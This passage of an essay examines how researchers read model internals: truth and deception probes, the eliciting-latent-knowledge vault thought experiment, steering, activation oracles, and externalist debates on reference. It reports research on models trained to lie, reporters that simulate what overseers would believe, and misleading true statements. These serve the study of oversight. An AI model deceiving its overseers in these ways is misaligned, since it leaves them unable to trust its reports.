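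Real data doesn't end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next tried a more natural distraction. They told the model that Alice was an expert and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They point out another possible explanation for this result. The prompt goes on to "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so the probe may just detect whether the same word appears twice. Using "Alice loved it" instead would help distinguish the two explanations, because it gives her opinion without the repeated word.

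Their third experiment avoids the problem. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice identifies the topics of texts correctly unless they are about companies, which she always gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt doesn't state her opinion on the final text. Nearly half the probes gave her wrong answer for companies, and they remained fairly accurate on everything else. Two simpler methods of finding groups in the activations mostly gave the correct answer.

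This is the case in the fourth row of the table of candidate meanings, and it shows that "true" is sometimes the wrong translation for what contrast-consistent search finds. The result may not apply to supervised probes, which did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But supervised probes also have some trouble when a model plays a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier truth and deception probes on models playing characters who contradict known facts, and reports failures.

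Levinstein and Herrmann found a simpler failure when they trained contrast-consistent probes on plain statements and their negations. The loss fell almost to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mostly learned which statements contained a negation. In one layer, the average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. Subtracting the average activations hadn't prevented this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to improve that step, notes that removing the most prominent difference leaves the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge either.

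Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that logical coherence can exclude some properties but can't isolate truth, so adding more logical rules would be of limited help. For example, let *C* be the claim that people commonly believe a statement *x*. The probabilities of "*x* and *C*" and "not *x*, or not *C*" always add up to 1, just as the probabilities of *x* and "not *x*" do, so requiring a sum of 1 doesn't rule out a direction that represents "*x* and *C*".

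Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model may behave like truth, in which case researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues, who like Burns have not counted these features, expect far too many for that, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent.

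### True, or what a person would judge true

The fifth candidate meaning is the hardest to separate from truth, because people have to judge the statements used to test it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system guards the vault using machinery too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what will happen if the system carries out a plan, including what the vault's camera will show.

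A thief might leave a convincing fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine after the diamond is gone. The predictor must represent this somehow, or it couldn't predict the footage correctly. The owners add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on simple situations where people can be sure of the answer.

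Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. One, the direct translator, looks up what the predictor represents and puts it in human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The other, the human simulator, uses only the plan and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

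The direct translator and the human simulator both answer yes when the diamond is plainly on its stand, and no when a thief plainly carries it off. If a thief swaps it for a fake that looks perfect on camera, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. That case would distinguish the two, but the people who label the training data would label it incorrectly. If such a case got into the data, its label would reward the human simulator.

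People can improve on this a little by staging the theft themselves. Because they know they planted a fake, they can train the reporter on the correct answer even though nobody could tell from the footage. This separates "the diamond is there" from "a person watching the footage would think so", but not from "a person who knew everything the trainers knew would think so". The same applies to a program in which researchers have planted a subtle bug.

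Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their version, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every fully capable system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or a simulator. They give the example of a system that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even when all the labels are right, they write, it is "underdetermined" whether the system learns to predict correctness or the engineer's labels.

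The second theorem rules out a guarantee that training will go right, but it doesn't establish how often training goes wrong. It also covers only training methods that don't favor one system over another when both perform equally well. It may not apply to a method that uses information about a system's internal workings, or that favors one kind of system for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest using evidence from a model's internals as feedback in training.

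The Alignment Research Center invited proposals for choosing the direct translator. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator's answers depend only on what the camera shows, so they should vary less than the translator's. The organisation's counterexample was a reporter that could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among all the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would vary by any amount desired without showing the owners whether the diamond was there.

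This is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy, because the reporters give different answers about the fake diamond, and opening the vault and testing the stone would show which is right. They also compute their answers differently, which a study of their internals might reveal. To show that there is no fact about what a reporter's answers mean, a critic would need two readings that still agreed after both checks. Friedl and colleagues come closest to this when they explicitly assume that the people and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They ask what an honest answer would be if nothing in the system's picture of the world corresponded to the question.

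### What deception probes detect

Many researchers want truth directions to tell when a model is lying, but a truth direction would give them only part of what they need. Chalmers points out that a system can represent a claim because it believes the claim, wants it to be true, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. A model that reads "Chicago is in Canada" may well represent the statement as false without having said anything.

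Deception probes are meant to detect when the model itself is being deceptive. Typically, researchers give a model the same simple material under two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, and train a probe to tell the resulting activations apart. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude that a pair of instructions captures the intention to deceive rather than anything specific to the content of the lie. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked. Earlier probes had also flagged honest replies as deceptive.

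A single general-purpose probe raised the AUROC for detecting deception by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, although the researchers chose in hindsight. If a different probe works best for each type, "deception" may be too broad a label for any one of these directions, whereas "say" and "hope" were too specific for Koryak *ivək*.

"Intention to deceive" is itself a translation, and "somebody has told me to deceive" is a rival one. Both fit when a model lies because it was instructed to, but only the first fits a model that has learned in training to lie unprompted. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models, whose hidden beliefs showed in their written reasoning, and tested four lie detectors on them. All four had worked on prompted lies, and had worked better in more capable models. On the trained models, every detector based on activations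 or output probabilities got much worse. The only detector that stayed strong was a model that read the written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were readable there.

The drop fits the second translation, but there are other explanations, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives one for truth probes. When a model always answers honestly, its answer is the same as the true answer, so a probe trained only on honest contexts can't distinguish the two. When the model switched to answering falsely, these probes scored near 0, as though its activations had truth and falsehood reversed. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 at the same layer. The activations therefore still contained the information, but the first probes' training data had no deceptive contexts to separate the truth from the model's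 answer.

A speaker can deceive without saying anything false, as when a mother of three tells her colleague "I have two", which is true but leaves a false impression. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead in this way. Misleading truths would be a good way to test whether a probe detects false statements or the intent to deceive, because only a probe for intent should respond to "I have two".

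## Changing a model's internal state to test a reading

A linguist can change the situation and see whether a consultant's judgment changes, but can't change a single thought in the consultant's head. An investigator studying a model can alter its activations and ask the same question again to see whether the answer depends on them.

One way to test a reading is steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. *Line of Sight* (2025) studied models that accept pictures and took the difference between the average activations for two kinds of picture. It then added this difference to the activations for a picture of one kind, to see whether the model would caption it as the other.

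Steering replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*d*, where *d* is the direction and α is the strength. In the imaginary model whose true statements averaged (3, 2) and false ones (1, 1), the truth direction was (2, 1). With a strength of 1, steering moves an average false statement to (3, 2), the average for true ones. With a strength of 5, it moves the statement to (11, 6), which may be unlike anything the model computes without steering.

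The other method, interchange, copies an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. The copied numbers come from a real run, so they can't be far larger than those the model produces itself, but they may still fit badly with the rest of the new run.

### A small interchange test

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An investigator thinks that in some middle layer, the activation at the word "Dallas" represents Texas. But the model has already read "capital" by then, so the activation might represent the answer, Austin. In sentences about capitals, changing the state also changes the answer, so these sentences alone can't distinguish the two readings.

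The investigator runs the sentence and saves the activation at "Dallas" in that layer. Next, they run the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answers "Sacramento". They run the "Oakland" sentence again, but replace the activation at "Oakland" with the saved one and let the later layers continue as usual. Finally, they do the same with a sentence about the state's largest city.

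| Sentence that receives the saved activation | Normal answer | If it represents Texas | If it represents Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" | Sacramento | Austin | Austin |
| "The largest city in the state containing Oakland is" | Los Angeles | Houston | Austin |

Only the second row is a contrastive context. If the model still answers "Los Angeles", the test supports neither reading. The model may not use that activation, or at an earlier layer it may have passed on the information about Oakland. An answer like "blue" would suggest that the copying had disrupted the model.

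"Houston" would count against "Austin", but it would leave open a third reading, that the activation represents Dallas and later layers compute the state. The investigator could test this by asking for the first letter of the city's name, but the answer "D" would not show that Texas was missing, because an activation can represent several things at once. Researchers have also proved that many readings can pass interchange tests if there are no limits on how a reading may be matched to the activations.

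*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a similar test that Jack Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude Haiku 3.5. When they suppressed a component associated with Texas and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Taken alone, this result is like the first row of the table, because a component that meant "Sacramento" would have had the same effect. The components also belonged to a second network that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude. But the answer came from Claude itself, so a bad imitation would probably have predicted changes that didn't happen.

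### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a simple example, using models trained to continue sequences of balanced brackets such as "([])". Probes could recover each bracket's nesting depth from the activations, but removing the part of the activations that these probes read hardly changed the models' behaviour. A model can choose the right kind of closing bracket by tracking which bracket is still open, without counting the levels of nesting.

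*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the same gap for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then removed different sets of features from the model. They chose one set by how closely each feature aligned with the probe, and another by also considering how active each feature was. Removing the second set flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the first. So the features that best matched the probe were mostly not the ones that affected the model's answers.

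Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet replacing those activations flipped the models' answers. Failed steering doesn't prove that a concept is absent either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a form that a difference between two averages doesn't capture.

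Many philosophers hold that a state counts as a belief only if it affects what a system does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this condition to the truth direction, which Marks and Tegmark also tested by intervention. Moving activations along this direction made their models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. This is evidence that the models use the direction, which a probe could not have provided. Williams and colleagues also distinguish the internal pattern that carries a meaning (the "vehicle") from the meaning it carries (the "content"). Steering can identify a vehicle without determining its content.

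### Effects that don't fit the label

Zhao and colleagues found that adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. An investigator who counted only refusals could have labelled both directions "harmful". Telling them apart required the question about the cake request.

Before asking what a direction means, the investigator should check whether an arbitrary change of the same size would have the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares its directions with others of equal length, with directions found from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and with directions that disrupt unrelated text equally. The real directions shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, and the controls shifted it by almost nothing. The paper adds that this doesn't show that a direction is the model's only representation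 of the behaviour.

Quite different directions can have the same effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) covers vectors that researchers trained to give a codename a meaning, for example to make "City 12345" stand for London. The trained vector was usually nothing like the expected one, which is the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the codename. Training again from another random start also produced a different vector.

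*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests directions that are supposed to make a model carry out a particular task. In a Llama model, the labelled direction had an effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions of equal length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the labelled direction had an effect of 0.544, but three of the comparison directions had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. A researcher who tested only the labelled direction in Qwen would have seen a clear effect and might well have believed the label.

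The same paper includes a test that works like Deal's use of negation. Suppose a model answers "A" for positive reviews and "B" for negative ones, and a direction pushes it towards "A". The direction could mean "positive" or just "say A". If the investigator swaps the labels, a direction that means "positive" should push towards "B". When the researchers remapped the labels in their own task, the models without steering followed the new rule, but the effect of steering did not reverse, so at least part of that effect was tied to a particular output.

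Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to show whether models have states like beliefs unless researchers combine them with severe tests of behaviour in varied contexts. The Qwen result supports them. However, a better set of interventions exposed the problem, so stopping after the first success is as much to blame as looking inside the model.

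### Models that put activations into words

Steering and interchange require the investigator to think of a reading first. Researchers have therefore trained models to describe activations in English, since the descriptions could suggest readings that nobody had thought of.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles from copies of the models they wanted to study. They give the oracle a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by a placeholder, and add the other model's activation to the oracle's activations at the placeholder. They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the text that had produced the activation, some about hidden instructions, and some about the words just before or after.

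They then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. It also guesses when it lacks the information to answer, because its training didn't teach it to express doubt.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a method that doesn't need known answers. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the original. For three Claude models, the recovered activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's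 summary for general readers, explains that the descriptions can't be checked directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes.

But a description can be false even when the activation is recovered well from it. Suppose the first copy swapped "Rome" and "Paris" in its descriptions, and the second copy swapped them back before reading. The second copy would recover every activation as accurately as before, but a human reader would be wrong about both cities. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that this holds for any consistent relabelling, so no recovery score can guarantee that people will read the descriptions correctly.

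Denamganaï cites an experiment with a similar result, in which researchers started one such system on implausible descriptions. It ended with a recovery score of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard system, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard system. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that ordinary training makes descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do but also adds more unsupported details.

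Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the invented details and recommend reading the descriptions for their themes. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the users for native Russian speakers. This led the researchers to look for training examples that might have caused the behaviour, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

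### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A description can be correct but reveal nothing about the activation, because the describer might reconstruct the input text and answer from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained describer given Llama 3's activations averaged 0.64, as did an ordinary copy of Llama 3 given only the text. The average was the same when the researchers trained another model to rebuild the text from the activations and gave the rebuilt text to Llama 3. So these questions can't show whether a describer reports anything besides the input.

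They then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and controlled which model learned these facts. The describer received activations from a target model whose prompts didn't contain the answers.

| Who had learned the facts | What an accurate describer should score | Trained describer's scores on six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | above 0 | 0.00 on all six |
| Both models | above 0 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
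| Only the describer | 0 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

The last row is the most damaging, because the describer attributed facts to the target that it had never learned. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the last two tests had at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact, but a lucky guess isn't a report of the target's knowledge either.

Some describers do better than the zeros in the first row. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with more varied training. They taught models facts about 100 invented people, shuffled so that a name like Maria Silva gave no clue to the person's favourite food. The target then read only "My name is" and the name, and the oracle had never learned the facts. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without the oracle training to about 14% with it, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. Training may have helped partly by teaching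 the oracle to answer in the right form, but these results are hard to explain unless some of the information came from the activations.

The oracle may not be the only cause of the low scores. The targets answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not have firmly encoded the facts.

Denamganaï tested how much detail about a conversation survives in a description of a model's activation. A judge model had to pick out a true account of the conversation from up to eight false ones, each with one or two claims changed. Given a description from the wrong conversation, the judge scored 0.563 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because it could guess some answers from the wording alone. Given the right description of Qwen 2.5's activation, it scored 0.615. The right description therefore closed 12%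 of the gap between 0.563 and 1, while the conversation itself closed 99.7%. The judge did much better when it used descriptions to identify which conversation an account came from, so the descriptions convey the subject of a conversation but few of its details.

A describer would be most valuable for facts that aren't in the text. Denamganaï also tested one such fact, whether a hint had changed Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint might be a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Qwen sometimes switched to D because of the hint and sometimes would have chosen D anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, and only a separate run without the hint can distinguish them.

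On one set of questions, a probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations contained some of the information, but none of the 465 descriptions mentioned a hint. The results for Gemma 3 were similar: the probe scored 0.87, and none of the 630 descriptions mentioned a hint. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better, but its only prompt was "Describe this text", and a direct question about the hint might have worked.

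### Checking the interpreter

Linguists who don't share a language with a consultant sometimes work through an interpreter. An interpreter who knows the community well may report what a speaker would normally say instead of what this speaker said, and will often be right. A describer made from a copy of the target model can also guess correctly in this way. Linguists can address the problem by using cases where the speaker's answer differs from what the interpreter would expect, and the same remedy works for a describer.

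For a describer, that could mean training two copies of a model on different facts. One learns that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza, and the other that it is sushi. Both then read "My name is Maria Silva". A describer that draws on the activations should answer "pizza" for the first copy and "sushi" for the second, while one that relies on the text or its own knowledge will give the same answer for both. The answers also have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of released oracles in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check.

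Investigators can also test a description of an activation by editing it, much as plug-in evaluation replaced a new word with the model's account of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but their instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one activation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference between the two. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

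They take this as evidence that the description captured what Claude believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output. Asking the steered model which numbers the formula penalises could separate some of these readings. It should answer "even" if steering makes it treat even numbers as penalised, but there would be no reason to expect that answer if steering only pushes it towards odd numbers.

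Even an accurate description of a model's internal state contains English words that need interpreting. If the description says that the model "sees this request as harmful", the investigator can return to the forbidden cake recipe and run the describer on the model's activations with and without the rule against recipes. If the word "harmful" appears only when the rule is present, it covers forbidden requests as well as dangerous ones.

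## Whether a model's words refer, and what fixes the reference

Many people use the words "elm" and "beech" without being able to tell the trees apart. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, writes that he is one of them and that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. If his concepts fixed what his words refer to, both words would refer to the same trees. But if he called a beech an elm, he would be wrong, so his "elm" must refer to elms.

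Putnam's explanation is that speakers divide the work. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a metal really is gold. Everyone else can talk about gold by relying on those few. In the same way, Putnam's word "elm" refers to elms because other English speakers can recognise them.

Putnam's most famous example works even without experts. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O that looks and tastes the same. People there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet, chemists included, knew what the liquid was made of. An Englishman of that year and his exact double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts, yet Putnam argues that the Englishman was talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, because each used "water" for whatever was the same liquid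 as the stuff around him.

This is externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, argues for a similar view of names. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness theorem. Suppose a man called Schmidt really proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. If "Gödel" meant "whoever proved the theorem", people who used the name would have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thinks they would obviously have been talking about Gödel and had a false belief about him.

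On Kripke's account, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of this chain who uses the name refers to the person the parents named, even if they have forgotten where they heard it. But each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as whoever they got it from. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, he doesn't refer to the French emperor when he calls the aardvark by that name.

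### The argument that models inherit reference

A language model trained only on text has never seen an elm or met a mathematician. One might conclude that its words can't refer, because the way symbols are arranged doesn't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this is a mistake. Their argument has four steps:

1. A speaker can refer to something without having experienced it, knowing anything true about it or being able to recognise it. Their example is Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano.
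2. Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. He belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. The text that a model trains on has the same kind of history, so it is more than a string of symbols.
4. If the model belongs to that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

Mandelkern and Linzen count fluent conversation as some evidence that models belong to our speech community, but they don't claim to have shown it. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

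To make the conclusion more intuitive, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can write about Peano. The example shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human, so anyone who doubts that models have minds can agree about Izzy and still reject step 4.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects to the second step. Every sample of water in the history of the word "water" also contained oxygen, so the history alone can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. Relying on chemists doesn't obviously help, since they use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment. In Kripke's account, speakers' intentions help fix the reference. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had such intentions,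 or if reference turned out not to need them, but doubts that either is true.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated part of this. They think it plausible that a speaker must intend to use a word the way the community does, as long as that intention can be implicit, as it is in a small child. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

### The internalist reply

Internalists hold that a word gets its meaning from the mind of the person using it. Baggio and Murphy take this view in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), which replies to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. They first point out that the argument covers few words. The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but the history of "democracy" leads back only to concepts. Words like "here" and "us" need a speaker who is somewhere and has particular people in mind. A narrower version of the argument avoids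 this objection. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the philosopher Koch defends inherited reference only for proper names and certain other terms.

Baggio and Murphy also object that models don't process words. A tokeniser may split "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history as a word. This objection seems weak, because a printer who sets type letter by letter still prints words that refer.

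Their deeper objection is that people, not words, refer to things. Luke's message seems to us to be about Peano because of how our minds interpret it, and an ant trail of the same shape would give our minds the same data. They argue that even if the outside world helps settle what a word refers to, facts about the speaker's mind must explain how the word comes to refer at all. They think models lack the mental structures this requires.

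Although Baggio and Murphy hold that a model can't refer to Peano, they still want to call its sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" false. They suggest that the sentence is about Peano because it would be about him if a person had written it. For someone checking a model's claims, this view is nearly equivalent to inherited reference, because on both views one finds out whom the sentence is about by looking at how people use the name.

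### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They conclude that what models write has no literal meaning, and that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

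Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means one. What she said still seems false, so her intention must have determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They then argue that intentions and beliefs about meaning must always help determine which language is in use, because the same sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages.

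The strongest reply to this premise may be that meaning can be copied. A photocopier has no intentions, but "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page still refers to Shakespeare. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that the new sentences models write can inherit meaning too. They imagine a program that takes a real sentence about Shakespeare, swaps in another name at random and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false, but it is still intelligible because the program preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence. They argue that a language model similarly preserves the intelligibility of its training text, and that a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

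Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that models are sensitive only to statistics. If a community wrote the same texts as English speakers but meant very different things by them, a model trained on those texts would be identical to one trained on ours. That community would find its model's output as intelligible as we find ours. The case resembles Twin Earth, where identical speakers refer to different things, and an externalist would expect the two models to refer to different things too.

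Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better objection, which concerns names that many people share. A copy of a page inherits its reference from one original, but a model has learned "Muhammad" from texts about many people. The user has often said which one they mean, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker can borrow a meaning from somebody else, as Sita would if she merely repeated that someone had seen a bat. Their objection is therefore strongest when nothing in the conversation indicates which person is meant.

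As for the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye count implicit intentions, which a speaker need not be able to state. They define an implicit belief about a word as an internal state that corresponds to what the word stands for, and an implicit intention as a link from such a state to what the speaker says. They argue that models have neither, partly because training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and partly because "bat" gets the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

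This is true of the embedding that a model looks up first, but each later layer can draw on the words that came before. The activations at "bat" can therefore differ between a story about a cave and one about a cricket match. An investigator could copy the activations from the cave story into the cricket story and ask the model whether the bat is alive. If the answer changed from no to yes, the model would have an internal state that distinguishes the two meanings and affects what it writes.

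That would meet much of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, although they could reply that the state represents only which words go together, not animals. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Pavlick's similar view that researchers should settle such questions by studying models' representations, not by thought experiments alone.

Another way to resist the premise is to argue that meaning requires less than an intention. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat has a goal, such as keeping a room at 70 degrees, without having a mind. If models have goals in this sense, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need to show why such goals aren't enough for meaning.

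### A model that gets elms wrong

Suppose a model that accepts pictures applies the word "elm" to every tree with oval, saw-edged leaves. It labels elms correctly and doesn't apply the word to beeches, but it labels hornbeams "elm" too, because their leaves look similar. An investigator can work out this rule by showing the model a few hundred photographs. The rule is the model's concept, and it doesn't match the botanists' concept of an elm.

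What the word refers to is a separate question. If the community fixes reference, the model's "elm" refers only to elms, and the model is wrong when it calls a hornbeam an elm, just as Putnam would be if he called a beech an elm. If the model's own rule fixes reference, its "elm" refers to both elms and hornbeams, and the model has made no mistake. Both views predict the same answers to all the photographs, so those answers can't show which view is right.

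The investigator can test whether the model defers to experts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam requires members of a linguistic community to intend to refer to the same stuff as other speakers, and calls for experiments on whether models can defer in this way. The investigator could show the model a hornbeam and add a remark about it.

| Remark about the hornbeam | If the model defers to experts | If it keeps to its own rule | If it gives in to anyone |
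|---|---|---|---|
| None | "elm" | "elm" | "elm" |
| A botanist has examined it and says it isn't an elm | "not an elm" | "elm" | "not an elm" |
| A passer-by who can't tell trees apart says it isn't an elm | "elm" | "elm" | "not an elm" |

Testing a word like "chair", Putnam's example of a word that needs no experts, would also help. A model that understands which words depend on experts should keep calling an ordinary kitchen chair a chair even if a furniture historian objects.

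Even if a model defers perfectly, you can't tell from the model which trees the word's history traces back to. Imagine training one model on everything written in English by 1750, and another on the same texts from Twin Earth, with the same random starting values. The two models would have identical weights, so no question or intervention could tell them apart. Yet if Putnam is right and models inherit reference, "water" refers to H₂O in one and to XYZ in the other. To learn which, an investigator would have to find out where the texts came from.

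Elicitation reveals the model's concept of an elm. If the model's word "elm" does refer to elms, the investigator learns that from the history of English. A strict internalist would say there is no separate fact about reference to learn. In either case, predicting the model's behaviour requires knowing its concept, because a model whose concept of an elm also covers hornbeams would mark both if told to mark every elm for felling. Similarly, a model's word "harmful" could refer to harmful requests even if the model applies it to whichever requests its developers trained it to refuse.

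### Words with no community behind them

The inheritance view has most trouble with new words, which have no earlier use from which to inherit a reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Reign of Terror and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre, although probably no one had called him that before.

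The user asked for a name that stands for a real person, but Lederman and Mahowald think the reference of "Marion Starlight" doesn't depend on the user's intentions. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random text generator had produced the same request by chance. A simpler explanation of the output is that the model intended the name for him. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind that they take seriously without fully endorsing, a system has intentions if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. On that theory, invented names are evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise.

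"Marion Starlight" comes with a description in ordinary English, as "Jack the Ripper" did when the London police used it for whoever had committed certain murders. The trained word *blick* had no such description, but one could treat the researchers who trained it as a tiny community and say that it refers to one-sentence answers because they meant it to. On that view, their word for wrong answers refers to wrong answers, and the model's account of it as a call for random characters is a mistake, like Luke's about Peano.

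Nobody chose the new use of "Redwood". The inheritance view suggests that the word still names the organisation and that the model keeps misapplying it. But words can change their reference. After Banks misunderstood "kangaroo", English speakers kept using it for the whole family of animals, and it now refers to all of them. Kripke's test for whether a speaker has kept the old reference is what the speaker intends, but it is disputed whether models have such intentions. People might also adopt a model's usage. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how a community's practices change once they include models' outputs. If engineers started calling every safety test a "redwood", a community of speakers would share the new meaning.

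Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model's internal states refer to things if learning selected those states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. This account doesn't need a community. By this standard, *blick* could refer to short answers because training selected its embedding for producing them. But a one-sentence answer is usually terse too, so the training may fit both "one sentence long" and "terse". A botanist can settle whether a hornbeam is an elm, but no expert can settle whether a long single sentence is *blick* if the researchers' intentions don't count. The model's own judgments about such cases may then be the best evidence available.

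## Arguments that reference is indeterminate

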